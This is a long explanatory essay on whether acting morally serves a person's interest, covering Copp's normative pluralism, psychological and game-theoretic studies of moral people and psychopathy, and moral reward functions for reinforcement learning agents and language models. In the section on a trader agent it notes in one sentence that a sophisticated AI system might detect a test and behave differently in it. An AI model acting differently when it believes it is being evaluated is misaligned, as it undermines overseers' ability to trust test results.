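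Thomas's *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* describes Williams's doubts about trying to argue people into an ethical life from bare rational agency. Williams asked what use a professor's justification would be when men break down his door and take him away. The argument could still be sound if the men ignored it, but the example suggests that Clare might follow every step, admit that she is inconsistent, and still keep the money.

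### Copp on conflict cases

Most of these arguments are about whether Clare has *a* reason to tell the buyer. Even if she has one, her own advantage may give her a reason to keep quiet, so there is a further question about which she ought to act on, all things considered. David Copp (1997) argues that this question has no answer when morality and self-interest conflict. On his view, Clare morally ought to tell the buyer and ought not to as far as her self-interest goes, but there is nothing she just plain ought to do.

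To see why someone might believe this, suppose a philosopher offers a third standard that ranks morality above self-interest. Clare can ask what gives this standard the authority to decide. If the answer is that it ranks highest by its own measure, the same is true of morality and self-interest. If the answer is that a fourth standard ranks it highest, she can ask the same question about the fourth. *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False* (Case, 2016) quotes Copp's conclusion that the idea of a standard of "Reason-as-such" is incoherent.

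Sidgwick's dualism seemed to put a person under two contradictory demands of reason. Copp's view avoids the contradiction because the two demands involve different kinds of "ought". Similarly, a house can be a good investment and a bad place to live, and no one needs to say whether it is good in some further sense.

Case thinks Copp's position is unstable. Rudeness is a standard too, since we can judge acts by how rude they are, and so is the constitution of an imaginary society of Satanic grave robbers. If every coherent standard gives people reasons, then every act has endless reasons for and against it, and none of them makes any difference. If a standard gives reasons only to those who support it, as fans support a hockey team, then a person's own attitudes decide what she should do, and there is only one source of reasons. Case asks what justifies Copp in counting morality and self-interest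 but not, for instance, a standard that tells people to express their love for the moon. It is hard to answer without saying that some standards really deserve our attention and others don't, which sounds like the overall verdict that Copp denies.

Lopsided cases are also awkward for Copp. If a man can save a drowning child and only get a sleeve wet, most people would say that he should just do it, without adding "morally speaking". Copp can explain that they say this because they already care much more about children than about sleeves. The dispute probably depends mainly on whether that explanation is good enough, and Case's objection doesn't settle this. Even if there is an overall verdict, it might sometimes favour self-interest.

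If Copp is right, whether Clare has a reason to be good depends on the kind of reason we mean. She has a moral reason to tell the buyer but no self-interested one. Neither Clare, who keeps quiet, nor Ruth, who speaks up, makes a mistake in reasoning. An egoist who calls Ruth irrational is only pointing out that honesty cost her 1,500 dollars. The buyer can blame Clare without proving that she was irrational, because she wronged him by a standard that applies to her whether she accepts it or not. But no neutral argument can make her accept that standard, so her honesty depends on what the law can do to her and on what she learns to care about.

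## Do agents who act well fare better than those who do not?

Ruth's honesty about the gearbox costs her 1,500 dollars, but one sale doesn't show whether she or Clare will have the better life. Ruth may end up with closer friends, or Clare may end up with a bigger house and sleep just as well. Psychologists and economists have compared people who already differ in kindness, honesty or conscience, because no researcher can give moral principles to one group, withhold them from another, and compare their lives forty years later. They have looked at happiness, income, power at work and winnings in laboratory games, each of which is only part of a person's advantage.

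### Moral reputation and happiness

In *Are moral people happier?*, Sun, Wu and Goodwin (2025) measured how good people were by asking those around them, because they didn't trust people to rate their own virtue. Jessie Sun explains in Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others* that they chose which traits to ask about by having Americans rate many traits for moral relevance. Compassion, respectfulness, honesty, fairness, loyalty and dependability rated highest.

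The team first studied two groups of American undergraduates, of 221 and 286 students. Friends, relatives and partners rated each student's character, and the students reported how happy they were and how meaningful their lives felt. Students with better ratings tended to find their lives more meaningful, and in one of the two groups they were also happier. In the second study, of 711 Chinese employees, engineers in small teams rated one another confidentially. Those with better ratings reported more meaning and happiness.

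In a third study, Americans named two of the most moral people they knew, two of the least moral and two in between. The nominees rated their own well-being and named other acquaintances, who also rated the nominees' character. Again, the more moral people were happier.

These results count against the idea that goodness usually makes people miserable, but, as Sun points out, they don't show that it makes people happy. Unhappiness might instead cause bad conduct, since someone in constant distress may be too preoccupied to care much about others. A secure childhood might also make a person both kinder and happier.

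Reputation is also a risky measure of character. Glaucon's perfectly unjust man, whom everyone believes to be just, would score highest on this questionnaire, and his just man, who is put on the rack because everyone believes him unjust, would score lowest. Close friends are harder to fool than a whole city, and Sun reports that different observers agree to some extent about who is moral. Still, some of the happiness may come from a good reputation, whether or not the person deserves it.

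In *What is the moral person like?*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson used samples totalling 458 people to try to distinguish the part of a person's moral character that she and her acquaintances agree on from the parts that only she sees or only they see. According to PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self view reputation and shared perceptions*, people who scored high on the agreed part were more generous in a game about contributing to a common fund. Others also respected them more and saw them as more influential, but their overall well-being wasn't clearly higher. A person and her acquaintances may, however, share a mistakenly flattering view of her. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* argues for humility about what any such measure can establish.

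Another approach is to compare a person with herself at different times. PsyPost's *Aristotle was right* reports that people tend to feel better than usual when they show more compassion, patience and self-control than usual. A secure childhood can't explain this, because the person's childhood is the same both times. But a good mood may make her more patient, and feeling better for a day isn't the same as being better off over a whole life.

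### Generosity and income

Clare cares a lot about money, which happiness leaves out. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2018) studied income and number of children, because these matter most in economic and evolutionary theories that emphasise self-interest. *Study finds selfish people have fewer children and earn less money* (Dolan, 2018) reports that the researchers used four large surveys, covering nearly 60,000 people in Europe and the United States. Two of the surveys followed the same people over several years.

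According to Stockholm University's *New study shows unselfish people have more children and earn more money*, the researchers defined unselfishness as wanting to help others out of concern for their welfare. They measured it by how important people thought helping was and how often they gave money or time. The most unselfish people had the most children, but the moderately unselfish had the highest incomes.

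This pattern fits Hooker's view that limited benevolence is in most people's interest. If generosity raises income, it seems to do so only up to a point. Higher income could also cause generosity, since people with more money can afford to give more away. But in the surveys that followed people over time, those who were more generous at first later had larger increases in income, and a later pay rise can't cause earlier generosity.

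Something else could still cause both the generosity and the higher income. A trainee doctor on a modest salary might volunteer at weekends and see her income triple within ten years for reasons unrelated to the volunteering. The researchers suspect that generous people do better because they have stronger social relationships, but they can't test this with their data.

The number of children is a poor measure of advantage, as the kin-focused parents in the prehistoric simulation showed. Brent Simpson, one of the researchers, also says it is debatable how unselfish having more children is.

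The surveys also measured generosity but not honesty. A man who gives up his seat on the bus and donates to charity may cheat on his taxes. If his generosity wins him friends and his cheating saves him money, he will appear in the data as an unselfish person with a good income.

### Disagreeable people and power at work

Thrasymachus would have expected unscrupulous people to rise to the top. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) tested something close to this in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, which followed people who had filled in a personality questionnaire as students at American universities. Disagreeable people, in the psychological sense, tend to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, and are more likely to manipulate others for gain. About 14 years after the questionnaire, the researchers contacted the participants and measured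 their power at work, including their influence over decisions and rank in the organisation.

The first study had 457 participants, who reported their own power. The second had 214 other participants, and 540 of their coworkers also rated them. The results below show the difference in power, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait, with confidence intervals in brackets.

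| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| **Disagreeableness** | 0.045 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.020 (−0.12 to 0.15) |
| **Extraversion** | 0.252 (0.16 to 0.34) | 0.240 (0.11 to 0.37) |

Disagreeable people did not have clearly more or less power. The intervals allow for a small effect in either direction, but make a large one unlikely. The researchers found a clear effect of extraversion, so their methods could detect an effect of personality on power. Disagreeableness made no more difference in aggressive workplaces than in friendly ones.

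The coworkers' ratings suggest why. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less power. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

Anderson and colleagues point out that nasty people reached the top just as often as nice ones, so neither nastiness nor decency appears to help people get ahead. Their participants had attended elite American universities, and the results may differ elsewhere.

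The study provides less evidence about a prudent egoist. Disagreeable people tend to be unhelpful even when helping would benefit them, but someone like Clare could intimidate her colleagues or do them favours, depending on which worked better. A personality test might well record her as pleasant.

### Psychopathy in the Prisoner's Dilemma

To find people with much weaker moral motivation, some researchers have studied psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness, dishonesty and a lack of guilt. The two main measures they use are the Levenson questionnaire and the Hare checklist. On the questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with 26 statements, such as "I often admire a really clever scam", for a total score between 26 and 104. The checklist is scored from 0 to 40 and relies on a trained interviewer and official records.

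In 2008, Andreas Mokros and colleagues found that psychopaths cooperated less in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and won more. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (Balbuena, Kolla and Logan, 2026) describes the players as 24 male psychopathic inpatients and 24 men from the general population, and their opponent as a computer playing "tit for two tats", which defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row.

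A player can easily exploit this strategy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, someone who defects every other round is never punished and averages 4 points a round, against 3 for steady cooperation. So the result shows, as few people would doubt, that selfish play can do better than cooperation against an opponent who forgives too much.

Balbuena and colleagues used human opponents. They gave the Levenson questionnaire to 448 male students in Canada, recruited 31 with high scores and 29 with low ones, and had them play in pairs for 40 rounds. In each round, a lone defector got 5 points, two cooperators got 2.5 each, two defectors got 1 each and a lone cooperator got nothing. Each point was worth one cent. Students with high questionnaire scores won 73.5 points on average, and those with low scores won 74.0. If they had all cooperated throughout, each would have won 100 points.

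Balbuena and colleagues nevertheless argue that psychopathy can be an advantage. After adjusting for the players' choices and the type of pair, they estimate that high scorers earned about half a point more per round, but lost about one point per round when their partner was also a high scorer. Players who make the same move earn different amounts only if their partners move differently, so the extra half point would have to come from partners who cooperated more. Fear of retaliation could explain the extra cooperation. High scorers answered a defection with a defection 78 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for low scorers. Rates of unprovoked defection were similar, at 42 per cent for high scorers and 45 per cent for low scorers.

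If this is right, psychopathic traits benefit a person most when few others have them, as selfishness did in the tournament of moral rules. But the gain appears only after statistical adjustment, in a sample of 60.

The researchers also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. Tit for Tat drove out the strategies based on both groups of students. When the researchers replaced it with a version that sometimes defected without provocation and sometimes failed to retaliate, the high scorers' strategy took over. This took tens of thousands of generations because that strategy outscored the low scorers' by only about one point in 40 rounds, an advantage that can greatly affect evolution even if it hardly matters to an individual.

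### Why the experiments disagree

Three other experiments measured how people with psychopathic traits behave, but not whether they win more. In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* (Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues, 2021), 105 men in two Greek prisons played a single Prisoner's Dilemma against fellow inmates for money. Those who cooperated averaged 54.7 on the Levenson psychopathy questionnaire, and those who defected averaged 62.4. The rules of the game ensured that defecting always earned 2 units more than cooperating.

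The same men played a trust game, in which a player whose partner had trusted him could split 40 euros equally or keep 35. Those who kept the larger share again had higher psychopathy scores, 64.8 against 54.6. Other inmates played officials who chose between two firms' bids for a public project. Those who chose the larger bribe had an average psychopathy score of 40.4, compared with 25.8 for those who chose the better project. This comparison is less reliable because only 23 men played officials and some answers are probably missing, since 25.8 is below the lowest possible total for a completed questionnaire.

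*Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* (Kuper-Smith, Voulgaris and colleagues, 2024) found no clear link between psychopathy and selfishness among 35 German inmates whom clinicians assessed with the Hare checklist. Among the 24 who played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games, the correlation between psychopathy and cooperation was almost exactly zero. But with so few inmates, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.4 or more, and just five of the 35 passed the European cut-off for psychopathy.

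When the researchers asked these inmates to divide an imaginary 100 euros with a stranger, they gave away 41 euros on average, while people in other studies give away about 25 percent of the money. But the inmates also had reasons to look generous, since no real money was at stake, the experimenter sat at the table with them, and their therapeutic prison encourages consideration for others.

Testori, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 192 people play 30 rounds online as the owner of an electronics shop. In each round they chose between a standard price, which counted as cooperating, and a sale price, which counted as defecting. A face on the screen then reacted to their choice, such as by smiling or frowning. The opponent was always a computer, which played tit for two tats until the last two rounds,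 but the researchers told half of the players that it was human. The faces made no difference to cooperation. People who scored higher on "fearless dominance", a part of psychopathy involving boldness and low fear, cooperated slightly less, with a correlation of −0.17.

Testori and colleagues paid everyone two pounds whatever their score, so the shop's profits were only points in a game. More than half of the players behaved roughly as if they had decided always to defect. Against this computer, always defecting earns an average profit of about 21 per cent a round, always cooperating earns about 29 per cent, and defecting every other round, and in the last two, earns 34 per cent. Cooperating less therefore does not necessarily serve a person's own interests better.

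| Study | Opponent | Cooperation | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokros and colleagues | forgiving computer, many rounds | lower among psychopaths | higher among psychopaths |
| Testori and colleagues | forgiving computer, 30 rounds | slightly lower with fearless dominance | not reported |
| Balafoutas and colleagues | fellow inmate, one round | lower with high scores | not reported, but defecting always paid |
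| Kuper-Smith and colleagues | imaginary stranger, one round | no clear link | imaginary money |
| Balbuena and colleagues | fellow student, 40 rounds | no clear difference | equal before adjustment |

Differences between the opponents probably explain much of the difference in winnings. Selfish play gives an advantage when the game ends after one round or the opponent is too forgiving, but loses it when the other player can retaliate. Balbuena and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fearless dominance helped players against a forgiving opponent and hurt them against a harsh one. The differences in cooperation are harder to explain, because the studies also used different measures of psychopathy, different stakes and very different people.

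### Why psychopathy is an imperfect stand-in

Even a perfect experiment on psychopathy wouldn't show how an agent without a moral system fares, because psychopathy comes in degrees and people who score high on it may still accept some moral principles. The high scorers in the Canadian study averaged 66 out of a possible 104. They were ordinary students who cared less than most about other people, and some may have thought cheating was wrong.

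Psychopathy also includes traits that harm the person who has them. Part of the Levenson questionnaire measures an impulsive and self-destructive lifestyle. Clare is neither impulsive nor self-destructive. She cheats people only when she is about to leave the country. If impulsive people end up in prison or in debt, that is evidence that impulsiveness harms them, but it is little evidence of how Clare will do.

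Some psychopathic conduct isn't self-interested. Balafoutas and colleagues gave male inmates a series of choices about how to divide money with another person. They classed some inmates as spiteful because they would give up their own money to leave the other person with less, and these inmates scored higher for impulsive psychopathy. An agent that cared only about its own advantage would take the money. A person can also lack moral principles and still love her family and friends, which is close to the opposite of psychopathy.

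Another problem is that studies of inmates leave out people whose crimes were never discovered. Balafoutas and colleagues cite estimates that as many as 37 per cent of prisoners are psychopaths and that psychopathy is three times as common in business as in the general population. If both are roughly right, similar traits may lead some people to prison and others to well-paid jobs. Knowing which outcome is more common would tell us more about whole lives than any 40-round game, but a study would have to follow people from childhood and measure more than their income.

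### Chimpanzees and unfair offers

Animals might seem to offer a cleaner comparison, since there is little evidence that any of them accept principles as binding. Some of the best-known experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Rejecting a small offer in a single game therefore leaves that player worse off, but people often do it when they think the offer is unfair.

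Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello gave chimpanzees a version of this game in 2007. One chimpanzee chose between two fixed ways of dividing ten raisins, and the other could accept by pulling the tray within reach. The first usually chose the division that favoured itself, and the second accepted almost any offer above zero. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees maximise their own gains and don't care about fairness.

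Darby Proctor and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2013. Their chimpanzees chose between two tokens, one for an equal split and one that favoured the chooser. They usually took the selfish token when the partner was passive, but chose the equal one more often when they needed the partner to hand the token over. Proctor and colleagues took this as evidence that chimpanzees share a human sense of fairness. Jensen and colleagues objected that no partner ever refused an offer, so it isn't clear that the choosers feared a refusal or that the partners understood they could refuse.

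Self-interest is enough to explain the results of both experiments. A purely self-interested chimpanzee would accept two raisins instead of none, and would also share equally if it thought a partner might refuse. It would do well in a single game by accepting every offer, but if others learned that it never refused, they would have no reason to offer it more. Neither experiment ran long enough to show which policy leaves a chimpanzee better fed.

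### Averages and single conflict cases

The studies of happiness and income compare averages across many people, which can hide the cases where honesty loses money. Suppose that honest people earn 2,000 dollars a year more than dishonest ones because colleagues and customers observe their honesty and trust them. The seller whose fault no one can trace still loses 1,500 dollars by mentioning it. A survey would combine the gain and the loss, and would correctly show that honest people do better on average.

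For the same reason, even a perfect correlation between goodness and happiness would not show whether conflict cases exist. If the most honest people in a country were also the happiest, each of them might have been slightly happier after one safe fraud. To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that honest people can't commit such a fraud without losing whatever makes them happy. That may be true of someone with Ruth's conscience, but none of the studies tests it.

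For *Is It Good to be Good?*, a dissertation in education, Zhou (2026) asked 111 people aged 11 to 67 whether acting morally is good for the person who does it. Most said that it is, and often mentioned emotional and social benefits. Children were more likely to say so than adults.

Zhou then presented four stories in which people had to choose between doing right and looking after themselves. In two of the stories, the right choice was to help someone or intervene, and in the other two it was to refuse to steal or take a bribe. Each story had a version with low stakes for the person and a version with high stakes. When the stakes were high, most participants changed their answer and said that the moral choice was not good for the person or that the immoral one was.

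These answers are evidence of what people believe, which can be wrong. When Strimling and colleagues surveyed 400 adults, most expected selfish people to earn more, contrary to the income data. Zhou's participants may likewise have underestimated how much guilt or a lost reputation would hurt the person in the story.

Zhou also asked what the people in the stories should do. When helping or intervening would not be good for the character, participants often said that he could and should put himself first. They were much stricter about theft and bribery. Even those who thought stealing or taking the bribe would be good for the character overwhelmingly said that he had no right to do it and shouldn't.

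## What is self-interest in an artificial agent, and can a moral standard be added to it?

A researcher can train the same artificial agent twice, once on its own success alone and once with a moral standard added, and compare how the two versions act and how well they do. This is close to removing Ruth's conscience and watching how the rest of her life goes, which no researcher can do. But it isn't obvious what doing well means for a program, or whether anything can go well or badly for it at all.

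### Reward as prudence

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action and moves from its current state to a new one. A reward function, which the designers usually write, gives each step a number, positive for a reward and negative for a penalty. In one version of the video game Pac-Man, for example, the agent gets 10 points for eating a dot and loses 500 for running into a dangerous ghost. The agent begins by moving more or less at random. A learning algorithm then gradually changes its policy, the rule that links each state to an action, to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time.

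Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learning agent as maximizing its own reward. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) take this description literally for the sake of illustration and treat the reward function as the agent's standard of prudence. This standard distinguishes advantage from immediate gain, because an action that brings a penalty now can still belong to the policy with the highest total reward.

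The comparison works less well when applied to reasons. A person choosing between a cigarette and a run can see that the cigarette is pleasant but unhealthy and the run is uncomfortable but healthy. An artificial agent's reward is a single number, so an action can be good for the agent in only one respect. Knoks and Slavkovik find this strange, though a hedonist might not, since she also thinks a person's good is a single quantity.

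One argument is that morality is a separate standard with the same structure as self-interest, so it needs its own reward function. An action is morally right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most moral reward, regardless of its effect on the agent's self-interest reward. A conflict case arises when the two functions favour different policies.

Many designs don't separate self-interest from morality. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted Pac-Man to leave ghosts alone, although the game gives 200 points for eating a frightened one. They trained one policy on the game's rewards and another on a reward function inferred from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and a further algorithm chose which policy to follow at each moment. The inferred function penalised eating ghosts but also rewarded progress in the game. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that this function represents neither morality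 nor self-interest, and that there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

They prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which ranks several reward functions in a strict order. The agent first does as well as it can by the highest value, then by the next, and so on. This allows for more than one moral consideration, but the order never changes. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, yet in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. The supposedly ethical values also include the agent's own achievement. If achievement ranks above another value, the agent will sometimes put its own success before morality.

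A separate moral reward function can also be a bad one. In a deliberately silly example by Abel and colleagues, an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. Its best policy is to ask first and then do whichever the reward function scores higher. If the answer is killing, the agent gets 3 points for killing, which is the morally best act under that function.

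### Can anything be good for an agent that feels nothing?

A higher reward may not make the agent better off. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it, without necessarily becoming the agent's goal. A Pac-Man agent may have learned to seek dots, and might keep eating them even if someone changed the game so that standing still earned more. After training, the policy can keep working even if nobody calculates a reward. On this view, reward resembles natural selection, which can spread a disposition without benefiting the agent that has it.

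On a hedonist theory of well-being, nothing is good for an agent that feels nothing. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that such an agent can still have a good of its own. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person, in questions of political justice, is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good. The second is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's life go well. They argue that neither ability requires feelings, although they don't believe any present AI system has both.

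Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that sceptics take a disputed theory of welfare for granted when they say a program can no more have a good of its own than a spreadsheet can benefit from calculating a profit instead of a loss. An objective list of goods may include knowledge or achievement, and some desire theories don't require that desires involve feelings. They give the example of an artist who is devoted to his work and doesn't value his own happiness. If his life can go well by his own standard, they see no reason why an unfeeling system with a similar aim couldn't do well too.

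The sceptic can reply that the system would feel nothing about such goods, and that something which means nothing to an agent can't be good for it. Defenders of these goods answer that a good may only need to fit the agent's own values, even if the agent feels nothing about it. They also think it would be paternalistic to tell an agent it is wrong about what is good for it when it can describe and revise its own aims.

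The artist is an imperfect example, because he can still be disappointed when a painting fails, even if he doesn't think disappointment matters. And paternalism is only possible towards something that has interests to be wrong about. The argument is more convincing as political philosophy. Rawls wanted citizens with different philosophies to be able to share one idea of the person, so a state that followed him couldn't exclude artificial persons by assuming hedonism, though this doesn't settle whether hedonism is true.

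Even if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, they offer little support for treating reward as an agent's advantage. Pac-Man has no view of a good existence and can't revise one. When researchers call a simple agent "selfish", they mean that its training counts only its own score. That score is a useful stand-in for advantage in a game, but nobody has shown that a higher score makes the agent better off.

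### A penalty for betraying a cooperator

Suppose two artificial traders play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their designers add a moral reward, a term that scores conduct by a moral standard instead of by success. Here it is a penalty, p, for defecting against a partner who cooperates.

If the partner cooperates, an agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − p by defecting, so cooperating is better when p is greater than 2. If the partner defects, the penalty doesn't apply, and the agent still does better by defecting, which gets 1, than by cooperating, which gets 0. With a penalty of 3, the rewards are as follows.

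| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With this penalty, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes an assurance game, like the stag hunt. Let x be the chance that the partner will cooperate. Cooperating then earns 3x on average, and defecting earns (5 − p)x + (1 − x), so cooperating is better when x is greater than 1/(p − 1). That means x must be above 50 per cent with a penalty of 3, and above 20 per cent with a penalty of 6. If the designers instead penalised every defection by 3, the agent would cooperate with anyone, including partners who always defect.

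The penalty changes what the agent does but may not give it a moral system, just as a fine for hiding faults would not give Clare one. If an agent's total reward is its advantage, the agent gives up nothing by cooperating with a cooperator, so it faces no conflict case.

One could instead say that only the game points are the agent's advantage and that the penalty represents a moral standard. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator then gives up 2 points because of that standard. The calculation and the behaviour are the same under both descriptions. If the designers add the two numbers together before the agent learns from them, its training doesn't distinguish the part that was meant to be moral. This is a good reason to keep the functions separate, as Knoks and Slavkovik recommend, but separating them doesn't show that the agent accepts either as binding.

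Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest a test that doesn't depend on feelings. Rawls distinguished citizens who act from principles of justice from those who comply only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the important difference is that the first group would keep to the principles in other circumstances too, including when they would gain by breaking them. One can apply this test to the trader by raising the payoff for a lone defector from 5 to 10. With a penalty of 3, defecting against a cooperator then earns 7, while cooperating earns 3, so the trader will defect.

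People with moral systems also sometimes give in to large temptations, so the trader's doing so doesn't settle whether it has one. But Ruth would recognise that she had done wrong, while the trader would only have found the better move. The trader also can't apply its rule outside the game, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect an agent with a sense of justice to understand principles and apply them widely. The penalty makes the trader fair in the way that Kant's shopkeeper is fair. A more capable agent might pass Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's test. They point out that researchers can put an AI system through many more situations than any person, though they admit that a sophisticated system might detect a test and behave differently in it.

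### Moral rewards in three games

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) tested five moral rewards in repeated games. Their agents were simple learners that remembered only what each player had done in the previous round. Each pair played 10,000 rounds in each of 100 runs. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 2 each, and a lone defector got 4 while its partner got 1. The moral agents learned from their moral rewards instead of these points. The table shows each agent's outcome at the end of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

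| Agent | Source of its reward | With a selfish partner | With its own type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | its own points | both defect | both defect |
| **Utilitarian** | both players' points added together | exploited | both cooperate |
| **Deontological** | −5 for defecting if the partner has just cooperated | exploited | both cooperate |
| **Equality** | how equal the two players' points are | both defect | both defect in half the runs |
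| **Kindness** | +5 for cooperating | exploited | both cooperate |
| **Mixed** | half equality, half kindness | exploited | both cooperate |

Most of these results follow from the rewards. When its partner defects, a utilitarian agent can raise the total reward from 4 to 5 by cooperating, so it keeps being exploited. The equality agent avoids this because payoffs are equal when both players defect, as they are when both cooperate. This also gives it no direct reason to prefer cooperation, and it sometimes exploited the other moral agents. Tennant and colleagues found that it slowly learned to cooperate when they ran the games for longer.

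The deontological agent's behavior is harder to explain. After a partner has defected, the agent earns zero whether it cooperates or defects, so its reward gives it no reason to keep cooperating. It still kept cooperating in every run, probably because of how the learning program breaks ties. A real rule of conditional cooperation would require it to stop, and Tennant and colleagues say it remains to be seen how agents with a norm of punishing defectors would behave.

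The other two games give agents less reason to defect. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, being the lone cooperator is better than mutual defection. Two selfish agents cooperated in 21 per cent of runs, and selfish agents cooperated with most of the moral types in over 40 per cent. In the Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, selfish agents cooperated with most of the moral types in over 55 per cent of runs. Two selfish agents still defected against each other in 36 per cent of runs, since each had learned not to rely on the other.

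In all three games, pairs of utilitarian, deontological, kindness or mixed agents always cooperated and produced the best results for both players. But two designers who each want their own agent to earn as many points as possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma face a Prisoner's Dilemma themselves. If both choose one of these cooperative rewards, their agents get 3 points each per round. If both choose the selfish reward, their agents get 2 each. If only one chooses the selfish reward, her agent gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each designer therefore does better to build a selfish agent, whatever the other does. The moral agents can't escape this, because they can't identify a selfish partner in advance or refuse to play with it.

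### Fine-tuning language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied the same idea to Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further after it had learned to use language) on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One version of the reward deducted 3 points for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and another rewarded the total payoff of both players.

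The model learned to follow these standards. Moral rewards could also make it unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned in earlier training on the game's own payoffs. When the fine-tuned models played four other games with different payoffs, some of the moral strategies carried over.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the new games were too similar to the one in training, and the training too long, to show real generalization. It also criticises the method for rewarding only the final choice, because researchers then can't tell what reasoning led the model to it. A model that picks the cooperative move in five small games may have learned something about payoff tables rather than a principle it could apply to selling cars.

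*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate examples, without any reward. The examples were the best moves, calculated with formulas from economics, for two kinds of player in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. One kind cares only about its own payoff. The other, which economists call *homo moralis*, also gives some weight, k, to the payoff it would get if its partner did the same as it does.

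When the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the partner cooperates, *homo moralis* values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − k) + k, or 5 − 4k, so it cooperates if k is more than a half. If the partner defects, it values cooperating at 3k and defecting at 1, so it cooperates if k is more than a third. A player with a k of 0.4 would cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. Few moral codes recommend this. This kind of training can make a model act like a player with the formula's preferences, but the model may have learned only to copy the answers.

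Language models can also learn to protect themselves from cheats, which the deontological agent of 2023 couldn't do. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes account of how an agent's actions affect its partner's. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated, and defected against one that always defected. This looks like the behavior of Gauthier's constrained maximizer, though in a repeated game a merely prudent agent has most of the same reasons to act this way. However, an agent interested only in points would exploit a partner that always cooperates, and these agents didn't. That may be only because they met no such partner in training.

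### Programs that test one another's principles

All these agents learn what a partner is like by playing with it, which doesn't help if they play only one round. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson let his programs test how a partner would respond before they made their own move.

A conditional cooperator in this setting cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. Danielson thought a reciprocal cooperator would do better. It cooperates only if its partner would cooperate in return and would defect if it defected. It therefore cooperates with conditional cooperators but exploits programs that cooperate with everyone. The table shows what each program earns against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

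| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Conditional | Reciprocal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Both kinds of constraint are more advantageous here than always defecting. The reciprocal cooperator comes first only because it gets 5 points by defecting against the unconditional cooperator. Without that program, it would tie with the conditional cooperator. Most people would think the conditional cooperator was morally better, so the most advantageous rule needn't be the morally best one, even when programs have access to each other's principles.

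Danielson also considered programs that could replace their own principle with a copy of another player's. A purely selfish program then has a reason to copy a conditional cooperator, because other conditional cooperators will cooperate with it afterwards. Copying changes the program rather than disguising it, since it runs the copied rule when it next meets a cooperator.

### Program equilibrium

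If two conditional cooperators each wait to see what the other does, neither acts. The simplest solution is for each to cooperate only with a program whose code is identical to its own. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), this idea appeared as early as 1984. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz used it to define program equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other's code, and neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

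If both players submit the program "cooperate if my partner's code is identical to mine, and otherwise defect", each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, even an extra comment in one program's code would make the two defect against each other.

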